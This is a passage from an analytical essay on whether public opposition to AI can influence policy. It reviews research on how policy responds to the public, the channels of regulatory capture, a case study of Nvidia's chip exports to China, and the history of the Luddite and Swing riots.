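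When Enns allowed for the difference between the two sorts of proposal, the coefficient for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33 and the one for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. He doesn't claim that this proves equal influence. In simulations where policy followed only the affluent, his corrected method still gave the poor a coefficient of 0.31, because the two groups' preferences are so alike. He also finds that the method behind the 2014 results depends heavily on an estimate of survey error that nobody can check. He concludes that these data can't show which income group politicians respond to.

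In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this changes the politics. Gelman thought most people had always understood the claim that the rich rule to mean that the rich have more influence, not all of it. Enns replied that many people took the claim literally, and that if it were literally true, the public could do nothing. For opponents of AI, the important difference is between having a little influence and having none, because they can increase a little influence by organizing.

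Enns also accepts that proposals are more likely to pass when the affluent support them more than the poor do, but he doubts that this always benefits the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. The cut was therefore the kind of proposal that is more likely to pass, even though most of the affluent opposed it. He thinks such proposals may pass more often because of narrower interests, such as billionaires or the largest corporations, whose wishes are sometimes closer to those of the affluent than to those of the poor.

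Enns compared the public with organized interests directly by putting the whole public's opinion into one model with the positions of business groups and of mass-membership groups such as unions. On a common scale, the coefficients were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The difference between the public and business groups could be due to chance. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who relies on public opinion, but it doesn't rule out that politicians were listening mainly to the better-off, because the public's views correlate at 0.95 with those of people at the 90th income percentile.

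None of these studies measured the influence of the people who matter most in AI. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. We can infer little from that family's influence about the influence of someone who can give $50 million to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu, 2025), a working paper, comes closer to measuring the influence of such donors. It found that the top 1% of donors tripled their share of campaign contributions after the Supreme Court loosened the limits on political spending in 2010. It also found that legislators' votes moved closer to the preferences of the wealthy over the same period, especially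 among legislators who got more of their money from these donors.

The dataset also leaves out proposals that pollsters never asked about. If a company keeps a rule from being proposed, the dataset doesn't count that as a defeat for the public.

The data do clearly show that policy is hard to change. According to Bashir, when at least 80% of middle-income people favored a change, it happened 47% of the time. When neither they nor the affluent favored one, it still happened 23% of the time. This inertia helps opponents of AI where a project needs approval, as a data center usually does, but hurts them in Congress, because companies can mostly keep releasing models unless a new law stops them.

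### Issues that voters notice

Averages over 1,779 questions mix issues that voters followed closely with issues that hardly anyone had heard of. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that this difference largely determines when business wins. He compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan set their rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Few voters cared about these rules. The managers knew more about them than politicians or journalists did, sat on the committees that drafted them, and generally got what they wanted, whichever party was in power. Culpepper contrasts this with executive pay, which can make voters furious. When voters follow an issue closely, a politician can gain by opposing business, and technical expertise helps business less.

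AI policy includes some issues that draw public attention and others that don't. Most people can form an opinion about a data center at the end of their road, but very few will ever read a rule on how a developer should test a model for dangerous abilities. If Culpepper is right, companies could lose many of the public fights over data centers and still write most of the testing rules.

Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) supports the same view. Smith studied issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, took a position over about four decades. The issues that unite business, such as taxes and labor law, are usually ones that voters notice and on which the parties differ. Smith found that legislators followed public opinion and election results on these issues, even when business was united. Business does better on narrow favors for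 one industry or company, which few other people watch. On the larger issues, its best hope is to change public opinion. A campaign by the whole AI industry against regulation might therefore be less effective than a quiet request from one company for an exemption.

Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated public opinion in each American state on 39 policies, including abortion, health care and education, and compared it with state law. They also measured the salience of each policy. States with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it (responsiveness), but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time (congruence). Both can be true if, for example, a typical state adopts a policy only after support passes 65%. States with 70% support then have the policy, while states with 55% support don't, even though a majority wants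 it. Mismatches were less common on issues that got more attention, and salience was among the strongest influences on how often they occurred.

These studies are comparisons, not experiments, and noticeable issues differ from obscure ones in other ways. For instance, they are often simpler, and parties may take them up because they expect to win. Still, Culpepper, Smith, and Lax and Phillips used different methods in different places and found a relationship in the same direction.

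Elections also draw attention. Mother Jones' *Congress Really, Truly Doesn’t Care About the Middle Class* (2012) describes a chart by Gilens in which middle-income voters had moderate influence in election years, though less than the well-off. The chart is weak evidence because it comes from the research that Enns disputes. But if the pattern is real, opponents of AI would do best to press for votes shortly before an election.

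### What a favor costs a politician

Economists often describe the choice between donors and the public with a formula from *Protection for Sale* (1994), by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman. In their model, a government chooses the policy that gives the highest value of

G = C + aW

where C is the total of contributions from lobbies, W is public welfare, and a is the weight that the government puts on a dollar of welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. Suppose that an exemption for AI companies would cost the public $50 million and earn the companies $20 million. If a is 0.1, the official wants at least $5 million to grant it (0.1 × $50 million), and the companies will happily pay. If a is 0.5, the price is $25 million, which is more than the exemption is worth to them, and they don't get it.

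Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi (1999) fitted the model to American trade policy and found a weight on welfare many times larger than the weight on contributions. Either the government cares a great deal about the public, or the model leaves out some other restraint on the government or something lobbies provide besides contributions. Their result concerns trade barriers, so it may not carry over to AI.

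One reason for a politician to put any weight on welfare is that voters may punish her if she doesn't. Salience should therefore raise a, and with it the price of a favor. But W stands for how well off people really are, and voters act on what they believe. A rough estimate of the electoral cost of siding with the companies is:

votes lost = net hostility × share who vote on the issue × chance that a rival offers the alternative

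Suppose 70% of voters in a district oppose what the companies want and 30% support it, so net hostility is 40 points. The legislator sides with the companies, and her rival is certain to promise the opposite. If 2% of voters choose their candidate on this issue, she loses 0.8 points of her margin (40 × 0.02 × 1). If 20% do, she loses 8 points. Opinion about AI is the same in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to salience. The calculation assumes that these voters would otherwise split evenly between the candidates and that they are as hostile as everyone else.

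In a seat she expects to win by 15 points, she can survive either loss. In one she expects to win by 3, the larger loss would unseat her, while the smaller one might be worth it if the companies' money could win her an extra point elsewhere. If the rival has also promised to help the companies, the last term is zero and she loses nothing, however angry the voters are. This is a real possibility for AI, since about half of Americans trust neither party to handle it. A challenger in her own party's primary also counts as a rival, which matters in districts where the other party has no chance.

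People who vote on a single issue often differ from the general public in their views on it. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Connecticut, the US Senate voted on wider background checks for gun buyers. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans were in favor, and few issues were more prominent. The proposal got 54 votes and needed 60. One common explanation, apart from the 60-vote rule, is that opponents of gun control were much more likely to choose a candidate on that issue alone. Most of the voters whose choice depended on the issue may well have opposed the proposal.

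Opponents of data centers seem to feel more strongly than supporters. In Annenberg's summer survey, strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by about nine to one. If only people with strong feelings vote on the issue, net hostility among those voters is about 80 points instead of 40, and the losses in the example double to 1.6 and 16 points. The supporters' advantage is money and jobs, which can still win votes on other issues.

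Politicians also have to guess how many people will care by election day. R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators worry about opinions that voters don't hold yet but might form if a challenger told them what their representative had done. The 2% may become 20% after a month of advertisements. Fear of this can restrain a legislator even when an issue hardly registers in the polls, if her vote is public and its effects are easy to explain.

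A ballot measure, which puts a policy question directly to voters, removes most of these uncertainties. *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives*, by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (2008), starts from the fact that each candidate holds positions on many issues, so politicians can ignore a majority on an issue that few people vote on. A ballot measure lets voters decide that issue separately. In the formula, this means that everyone who answers the question is voting on the issue, and the alternative is certain to be available. With the same 40 points of net hostility, the companies would lose by 40 points instead of 0.8.

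Opponents of data centers turned to ballot initiatives in 2026. Only about half the states let citizens put a law on the ballot, and there is no national equivalent. Companies can spend heavily to change minds during the campaign, and a court may strike down a law that passes. But the threat of an initiative is sometimes enough, because a legislature that expects one to pass may prefer to write a milder law itself.

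Besley and Coate made a related argument about officials in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003). Some states elect the commissioners who set electricity prices, and in others the governor usually appoints them. Few people choose a governor because of electricity prices, so appointed commissioners face less pressure from consumers and can more easily favor the utilities. Candidates for commissioner have little to campaign on except those prices. Besley and Coate found that states that elect commissioners were more favorable to consumers. In many states these commissions help decide how much of the cost of powering data centers falls on households, so how commissioners are chosen could influence whether anger about bills has any effect.

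### Why public pressure fades

Even an issue that decides elections may not do so for long. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described a typical pattern that he called the issue-attention cycle. At first only experts and activists care about a problem, though it may already be at its worst. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that something can be done. Gradually they realize how much a solution would cost and how much of the problem comes from things they benefit from. Many become discouraged or bored, another issue takes over, and the problem gets less attention, though public interest may return from time to time.

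Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if most people didn't suffer from it directly, if the arrangements that caused it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it wasn't exciting for long. AI fits this description in part. Few people live near a data center, and about half of Americans now use chatbots, which strict rules might make slower or more expensive. But AI keeps producing new events, and if many people lost their jobs to it, the first condition would no longer hold. Concern has stayed at about half of adults since 2023, already longer than a brief scare, but Downs's theory is about attention rather than concern.

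He also pointed out that agencies and programs set up at the height of a cycle tend to outlast it. A campaign that wins a binding law during its two good years may have achieved more than one that keeps people worried for ten years without winning a law. But the new agency will face the industry when few other people are watching.

Christopher Wlezien, one of the three political scientists who counted the victories of the rich, gave a different reason for pressure to fade in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). A thermostat turns the heating off once a room is warm enough. In the same way, people ask for more of a policy when there is less than they want, and stop asking when they get it. In symbols,

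R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of policy that people want, P is the amount they have, and R is their demand for more. Wlezien tested this on American public spending and found, for example, that support for higher defense spending fell after defense spending rose.

When pollsters ask whether the government has done too little about AI, they are measuring R, the demand for stricter policy. If the public wants a strictness of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 and has 3, that demand is 5. A law that raises strictness to 6 would cut it to 2, even if people feared AI as much as ever. Legislators could therefore pass a moderate law and face much less pressure for a strong one.

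People can only respond to the policy they think they have, so a law that appears to regulate at level 6 but actually regulates at level 4 may reduce demand for regulation as much as a real 6 would. Olney was counting on this in 1892. But if Congress overrode state AI laws and put little in their place, P would fall and demand for regulation should rise again, as long as people noticed. Demand could also grow without any change in the law if more capable AI persuaded people that they needed stricter rules.

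## How can officials be captured while the public objects?

People can object only to decisions they hear about, and they hear little about how companies influence officials. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles on AI regulation for signs of capture. Of the 75 articles from Reuters, 3% reported lobbying and 5% reported people moving between government and industry. The figures were 40% and 24% for the other 25, which came from a collection researchers had made of articles that seemed to show capture. The study doesn't estimate how common capture is, and its idea of a capture "mechanism" is broad enough to include hyping a product. The two people who read each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100.

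People who work on AI policy see more of this than newspaper readers do. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table shows the number of interviews in which participants named each channel of influence as important.

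| Channel | What the companies do | Interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, host dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund and shape research | 10 |
| Information management | Choose what officials learn about AI systems | 9 |
| Status | Use the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
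| Media capture | Shape news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give campaign money or flattering invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Wei and colleagues showed the interviewees a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, so the counts may be too high, just as prompted poll questions exaggerate salience. The counts also measure what experts notice, which may differ from what changes decisions. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three interviews mentioned Stigler's worry that companies would use regulation against their competitors.

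### Lobbying and access

A lobbyist brings arguments, draft wording and news of what other firms will accept. The official listens and perhaps changes a bill. One expert told Wei and colleagues that elected officials feel they have to take these meetings because a refusal looks like a snub. Trade associations add to this influence by presenting one position as the view of the whole industry, even if a few large members decided it. Many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

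According to figures that Wei and colleagues collected, the number of AI lobbyists in the United States rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, and industry hired 85% of the AI lobbyists in Washington. In 2023, senior members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI with industry. These figures are three years old, and they measure numbers of people and meetings, not money spent or votes changed.

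Frequent meetings with an official prove only that a company has access. Stronger evidence of capture would be, for example, a repeated pattern of draft rules changing after private meetings to match what the company had asked for, when the official had no good independent reason for the changes. The experts' examples from the EU's AI Act are suggestive. Companies pressed for a wide exemption for open-source models and for a higher threshold of computing power before a model counts as advanced. Favors are easy to hide in a threshold because a small change in the number can exempt a whole company, and few voters will ever read it.

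Public hostility therefore affects whether a bill passes more than it affects the bill's details. Registers of lobbyists and meetings help, since a journalist or rival candidate can use them to draw public attention to an obscure clause. Companies can also seek influence separately by spending on elections, an approach tested in the 2026 campaigns.

### Jobs before and after office

A company can offer an official a much better salary than the government pays. She might go easy on the company while she waits for the offer, or she might do nothing wrong in office and later sell the company her contacts. People also move from industry into government, and companies sometimes pay for government posts that have no other funding.

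Cédric O, a former French minister known as a critic of the technology industry, took a stake in the French AI developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company from parts of the AI Act. A top aide to U.S. Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Neither case shows that a company captured an official who was still in office.

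Better evidence would compare an official's decisions before and after she began discussing a job, and compare both with those of colleagues who stayed. The experts disagreed about how much this route matters in AI. Some thought it was a minor problem so far. Others expected it to grow once governments enforce AI rules, since the people who wrote them will know how to interpret them, and one expected it to become as large a problem as it is in the defense industry.

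Since voters can't remove an official who has already left, they can instead support a mandatory waiting period before officials take jobs in the industry. Such a rule is easy to explain and hard to oppose in public, but a long ban would also discourage engineers from joining the government. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI institute, von Knebel points out that regulators already struggle to compete with private salaries, and that lending staff between industry and government builds expertise while raising the same worry about loyalties.

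### Officials' own investments

An official who owns shares in a company gains when it does well, even if the company never contacts her. If she favors it for that reason, she has a conflict of interest and may have broken the law. But Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires the industry to act on purpose. Her favoritism would therefore count as capture only if the company had arranged or exploited the investment, though the harm to the public may be the same either way.

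Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, oversees the department that licenses exports of AI chips. He used to lead Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm that owns Newmark, which brokers data-center leases. Common Dreams' *Dems Call to Investigate Commerce Secretary Boosting AI Data Centers* reports that he transferred his stake to his adult sons in October 2025, months after the expected date, and that the administration had given him an ethics waiver to work on matters that could affect the firm. That December, 25 Democratic lawmakers asked the department's acting inspector general to check whether he had broken his ethics agreement. They alleged that his promotion of data centers was likely to enrich his family. The late transfer and the waiver are on record, but neither shows that he would have promoted data centers less without the family business.

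This may be the easiest route for an angry public to understand, and journalists can use disclosure forms to investigate it. But a cabinet secretary isn't elected. The president can dismiss him and Congress can impeach him, so the public has to act through people who may have reasons to protect him.

### Too little information, or too much

Lawmakers who know that they don't understand AI look for people who do, and *Law Proofing the Future* notes that the dominant companies supplying this expertise have a stake in the answer. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled the problem in 1991. In their model, Congress relies on an agency to discover the truth about a firm, and the firm gains if the agency finds the evidence but hides it. The firm can reward the official for her silence, though a job offer or other favor is worth less to her than it costs the firm. In simplified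 form, she reports what she knows if

s ≥ kR

where s is her reward for reporting, R is what the firm gains from her silence, and k is the value to her of each dollar the firm spends on her. Suppose that hiding a bad test result saves a developer $100 million and k is 0.05. Honesty would then have to be worth $5 million to the official, which is far more than any government salary. The other remedy is to reduce R, so that less money depends on one official's report. In AI policy, this could mean having a second agency repeat the test.

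Public anger can raise s if people treat an official who speaks up as a hero. But the public can't punish officials for staying silent about a test result that only the company and the agency have seen. Evidence of a gap between what the company knew and what the agency published would usually have to come from a whistleblower, a court case or an incident.

Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, described the opposite danger in a 2010 article on what she called "filter failure". US agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if they ignore a serious objection. Submissions have no length limit, so a company can send thousands of technical pages, and groups that can't pay experts to read and answer them drop out. The agency ends up hearing only from the industry, even if its meetings are open to all.

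Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in their study of comments on AI rules. They collected 13,698 comments and set aside 10,452 as too short to contain much. Individuals had sent 8,327 of those. The public does write in, but seldom at a length that agencies are likely to find useful. Businesses supplied much less evidence than other organizations, whose comments contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length.

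Trade associations complicate this result because they usually speak for businesses. They cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms did, so companies may leave the legal argument to their associations. Tran and colleagues also describe research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text, so a company that wants to change a rule may do better in a private meeting.

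The interviews with experts support this. Nine experts named companies' control of what officials learn as important, and only one named overload. Examples included OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and several firms' secrecy about their training data. Laffont and Tirole's problem therefore seems more pressing in AI than Wagner's. Voters can't check a company's test results, but they can support a law that makes companies disclose them and a budget for government engineers to examine them.

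### Outlook, status and research

James Kwak, an American legal scholar, developed the idea of cultural capture in a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. He argued that before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators were drawn to bankers' views because they saw bankers as members of their own group, looked up to them, and moved in the same social circles.

In AI, admiration seems to matter most. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another described executives who dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that people who really build AI aren't afraid of it. No interviewee suggested that regulators see themselves as part of the AI industry, as Kwak thought some financial regulators saw themselves as part of finance.

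Capture through a shared outlook is very hard to prove because the officials sincerely hold the industry's views. An investigator could check whether they demand more evidence from critics than from companies, or whether they keep a belief after the evidence for it is discredited. Public hostility might make an official's friendship with an AI executive embarrassing. It might also have no effect, because an official who thinks only engineers understand AI can dismiss the hostility as ignorance.

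Companies also influence the experts whom officials consult for a second opinion. They fund universities and control the computing power that researchers need to study large models. Birhane and colleagues point out that technology companies sponsor leading conferences on the harms of algorithms. A sponsor can also give a professorship or a seat on an advisory board to someone who already agrees with it, so that this person's views reach more officials. Comparing company-funded and independent studies of the same question would help show whether the funding biases the results. Most voters will never know who paid for a study, so public hostility can do little to reduce this influence unless it leads to public funding for research or strict disclosure rules.

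### The appeal to competition with China

Companies often tell American officials that regulation would let China win an AI race, which gives the officials a public-spirited reason to do what the companies want. Birhane and colleagues found that 49 of the 100 articles they studied contained an argument that justified companies' influence. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, and appeals to the national interest were among the top three.

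This argument works even when made publicly, and it can reduce public hostility as well as succeed despite it. In October's CNBC poll, about a third of voters wanted AI development to continue so that the country wouldn't fall behind. The argument may also be right about a particular rule. One test of a company's sincerity is whether it accepts the argument when doing so costs it money. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has wanted to sell them to China.

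### Did Nvidia capture US export policy?

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months and built a close relationship with Trump. In January the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case. Among other conditions, the exports had to leave enough supply for American customers, the buyer had to screen its own customers, and an independent party had to test the chips in the United States.

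Carpenter and Moss's test begins by identifying the public interest, which could be the aim of a statute, here the Export Control Reform Act. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats, argued in a letter published by Meeks's office that the chip sales to China would conflict with the policy Congress had set in that law. They added that the Justice Department had recently called such chips "integral to modern military applications". The administration disagreed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presents the sales as a way to strengthen national security. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that the country is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology.

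Objections came from both parties. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee, under a Republican chairman, voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict such exports. The vote strengthens the critics' case that the sales were against the public interest, but one committee can't settle the law's purpose.

Policy moved in Nvidia's favor. By May 2026 the department had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips requested from Nvidia and its rival AMD, according to Mathur in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The approved buyers included Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed in January 2025 as a company linked to China's military. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were also approved, though Eastland and Ford note in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that they weren't formally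 on the list at the time. A former White House official has questioned whether the department carried out any serious security review.

According to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, the head of export controls told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had shipped to China. Nvidia has since said that it stopped the shipments. In November the department made it harder for Chinese companies to use restricted chips in other countries. Capture requires a lasting shift, and the shift toward Nvidia may therefore not qualify.

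The weakest part of the case is causation. Nvidia wanted the decision, worked for it and got it, but no public record shows why it was made. AMD received similar permission, so it wasn't purely a favor to Huang, and Trump had his own reasons to help an industry on which he had staked economic growth. The accusation would be much stronger with memos in which officials advised against the sales, or evidence that Trump had opposed the sales until Huang offered something in return.

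Trump disclosed Nvidia holdings of between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, up from at most $1.3 million a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top*. The White House said that outside institutions manage the money with models that copy stock indexes, and that he can't direct them. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, who had donated to Trump's White House ballroom project, testified that he didn't know about the holdings. The shares give Trump a possible motive to favor Nvidia, but they don't show that he acted on it.

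The other investments belong to Cantor Fitzgerald, and the questions about them concern a different decision. American officials suspected Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips on to China, which Megaspeed denies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but Commerce had not, according to the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. House Democrats asked whether Cantor's interests had influenced Lutnick.

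Cantor had an Nvidia position of about $1.2 billion when Lutnick took office and nearly halved its declared holdings between September 2025 and March 2026, according to UA.News' *US Democrats request documents from Cantor Fitzgerald over Nvidia*. The firm says that it held the shares mainly to hedge clients' trades and that it had no influence on government decisions. There is no known evidence that Lutnick's sons had inside information. According to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Export Decision Reportedly Draws Democrats' Question*, Trump offered another explanation, that Lutnick might have delayed action to avoid "a blowup with China". If that is true, the delay was a foreign-policy choice.

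In November 2026 the government influenced a company's decision instead. Huang resigned during a scandal that led Nvidia's board to investigate whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. On November 17 the chairman said the directors did not intend to bring him back, but five days later they voted unanimously to bring him back. Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to them and "convinced them". The board confirmed that it had relied on "input from senior levels of the United States government" in judging the security risk. Unnamed sources said Trump joined a board meeting by phone, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors* notes that he did not confirm it.

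Trump's pressure on Nvidia to rehire its chief executive does not in itself mean that the company had captured him. If anything, its directors gave way to him. Boyle, Green and Trentmann, in *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or powerful backers*, quote a Columbia law professor who thinks the White House now seems to run the board. Still, the episode shows how closely Trump identifies Nvidia's success with the country's. Gioino (2026) reports in *'Totally involved'* that when Trump was asked whether the fall in Nvidia's share price had influenced him, he answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term". Huang may also feel that he owes Trump a favor, though he testified that he didn't believe Trump expected one.

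Public opposition had little influence on the original decision. Trump didn't need a vote in Congress, he can't run for president again, and export licenses are normally confidential. The House committee's bill had not become law by early December, when lawmakers were trying to attach a version of it to the annual defense bill. The approvals became public on November 19 only because the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, used a legal power to release them.

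By then the scandal had made chip exports front-page news, and the government had begun to act. Commerce issued its tighter rule on November 16 and blacklisted Megaspeed on November 23. In December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public and authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he refused to testify (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

The anger in that hearing was mostly about China and only partly about AI. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Warren calls for limits on AI but adds that Americans oppose arming China's military whatever they think of AI regulation. Opposition to arming China gave Nvidia's critics support from Republicans who want American AI companies to grow as fast as possible. A campaign to slow those companies down could not count on the same votes. It is also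 unclear how much the anger achieved. Commerce may have been preparing its new rule before the scandal, and the order of events does not prove either that public pressure produced the rule or that Huang's lobbying produced the approvals.

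## Did workers' resistance stop earlier machines?

English workers in the early nineteenth century had far less power over their rulers than Americans have over a president. At most 3% of the English population could vote, and Parliament had outlawed trade unions. Their attacks on machines show what hostility can achieve when few people can vote. The best-known attackers, the Luddites of 1811 to 1816, were less opposed to technology than their name now implies.

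### What the Luddites wanted

Luddism began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-worked frames that they often rented from merchants called hosiers. The knitters depended for their living on these frames, a technology about two centuries old. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they complained that hosiers cut piece rates, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, paid in goods instead of cash, and used wider frames to make shoddy stockings.

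In early 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold removed wires from knitting frames and left them in churches to put pressure on the hosiers. When that failed, they destroyed about 60 frames in one night. A public meeting then agreed to restore the old rates of pay, and the attacks died down until trade worsened in the autumn. In November, a group broke into a hosier's house at Bulwell and smashed every wide frame but left the standard ones alone.

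Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called this kind of attack "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters scattered over dozens of villages struggled to sustain a strike, because a hosier could always find someone hungry enough to work. Breaking the frames stopped the work even when replacements were available. A Nottingham magistrate gave a similar account in a letter of February 1812, printed in the National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*. He wrote that up to a fifth of frame workers in many places had been unemployed before the trouble started, that some hosiers had used this to pay less, and that resentment of those hosiers was the main motive. But the attackers didn't always spare frames whose workers were fully paid. A reward poster from the same winter describes an attack on five frames whose operators certified that they had been earning the full price.

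Farther north, workers objected more to the machines themselves. Yorkshire's croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woolen cloth by hand, broke the shearing frames that did their job. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked power looms. These workers had tried lawful methods first. In 1808 Parliament rejected a bill to guarantee weavers a minimum wage, and the next year it repealed the law that kept unapprenticed workers out of the woolen trades, despite mass petitions against the repeal.

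Parliament responded to the violence by making frame-breaking punishable by death. The government sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in Portugal and Spain in 1808. In January 1813 a special court at York had 17 men hanged, according to the National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. The main wave of attacks had ended a month earlier. EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, attributes this partly to the repression and partly to an improving economy.

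Hobsbawm thought most people were on the Luddites' side, including many small manufacturers who feared bigger rivals. He cited merchants and woolen manufacturers in Rossendale, Lancashire, who passed resolutions against power looms years before workers smashed them. He also pointed out that nobody in Nottinghamshire had informed on a single Luddite, but this is weak evidence of sympathy, because a proclamation issued in Ned Ludd's name in December 1811 threatened informers with death.

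Hobsbawm argued that innovating employers won despite hostile public opinion because they had the state's support. The state had not always sided with employers. When West Country weavers rioted in 1726 and 1727, ministers complained that employers were provoking the men by having them arrested, and Parliament approved an agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted. By the 1790s, governments were much more inclined to treat an attack on a machine as an attack on property in general.

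This looks like capture, but it would be hard to prove by Carpenter and Moss's test. Many members of Parliament were landowners who believed in free markets and feared a revolution like the one in France, so they would have protected property without any persuasion from mill owners. Cheaper cloth also benefited millions of people, so protecting the machines partly served the public interest.

Machine breakers sometimes won a delay. Riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept the spinning jenny, which spun many threads at once, out of wide use there until the late 1780s. After attacks in Wiltshire in 1802, most mills in the area went without new finishing machines for several years. Petitioners in 1816 recalled that Trowbridge had had none during the war, but complained that the number of machines was now "Increasing Every Day". Such a delay could let older croppers keep their trade for the rest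 of their working lives, but it did little for their sons.

### The threshing machines

Farm workers resisted machines more successfully in 1830. Before threshing machines, they earned up to half their winter income by beating the crop with a hand tool called a flail to separate the grain from the stalk and husk. Farms had little other work in winter. A horse-powered threshing machine let one person do the work of five.

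On August 24, 1830, about two dozen men broke a threshing machine near Elham in Kent. The magistrates could have sent the first men they convicted to Australia for seven years, but gave them four days in jail. Griffin thinks laborers elsewhere took the light sentence as approval. Within months, riots, fires and attacks on machines spread across much of southern and eastern England, along with threatening letters from an imaginary "Captain Swing".

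The rioters had other grievances besides the machines. The harvest had been poor, landowners had fenced off common land where laborers used to graze animals, and many rioters asked for higher wages or more generous poor relief. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the machines' part in the unrest. They searched old newspapers and farming surveys for threshing machines in 9,674 parishes, the smallest units of local government, and compared the results with a list of about 3,000 riots. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% in those without one.

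That comparison could understate the machines' effect if farmers avoided buying them where they expected trouble, or overstate it if something else about a parish attracted both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the effect. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soils, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to how likely their laborers were to riot. These parishes also had fewer riots in 1830–32, though not in earlier decades, when threshing machines were rare. By this method, they estimate that each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots.

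The figure is implausibly large if taken literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. It is probably too high in large part because the sources missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these (11%) had a machine in the newspaper advertisements. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect is roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is still strong. This estimate assumes that wheat-growing parishes had no other new reason to riot in 1830.

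Laborers who could leave rioted less. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more common land and laborers had less to fall back on. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive because they could not use the soil method here.

The government executed 19 rioters and sent 505 to the penal colony in Tasmania. Many farmers who had raised wages during the riots soon cut them again. Yet in many districts, threshing machines did not come back into general use until about 1840, according to Griffin, who calls this perhaps the rioters' greatest success. Arsonists burned the property of some farmers who repaired or replaced their machines.

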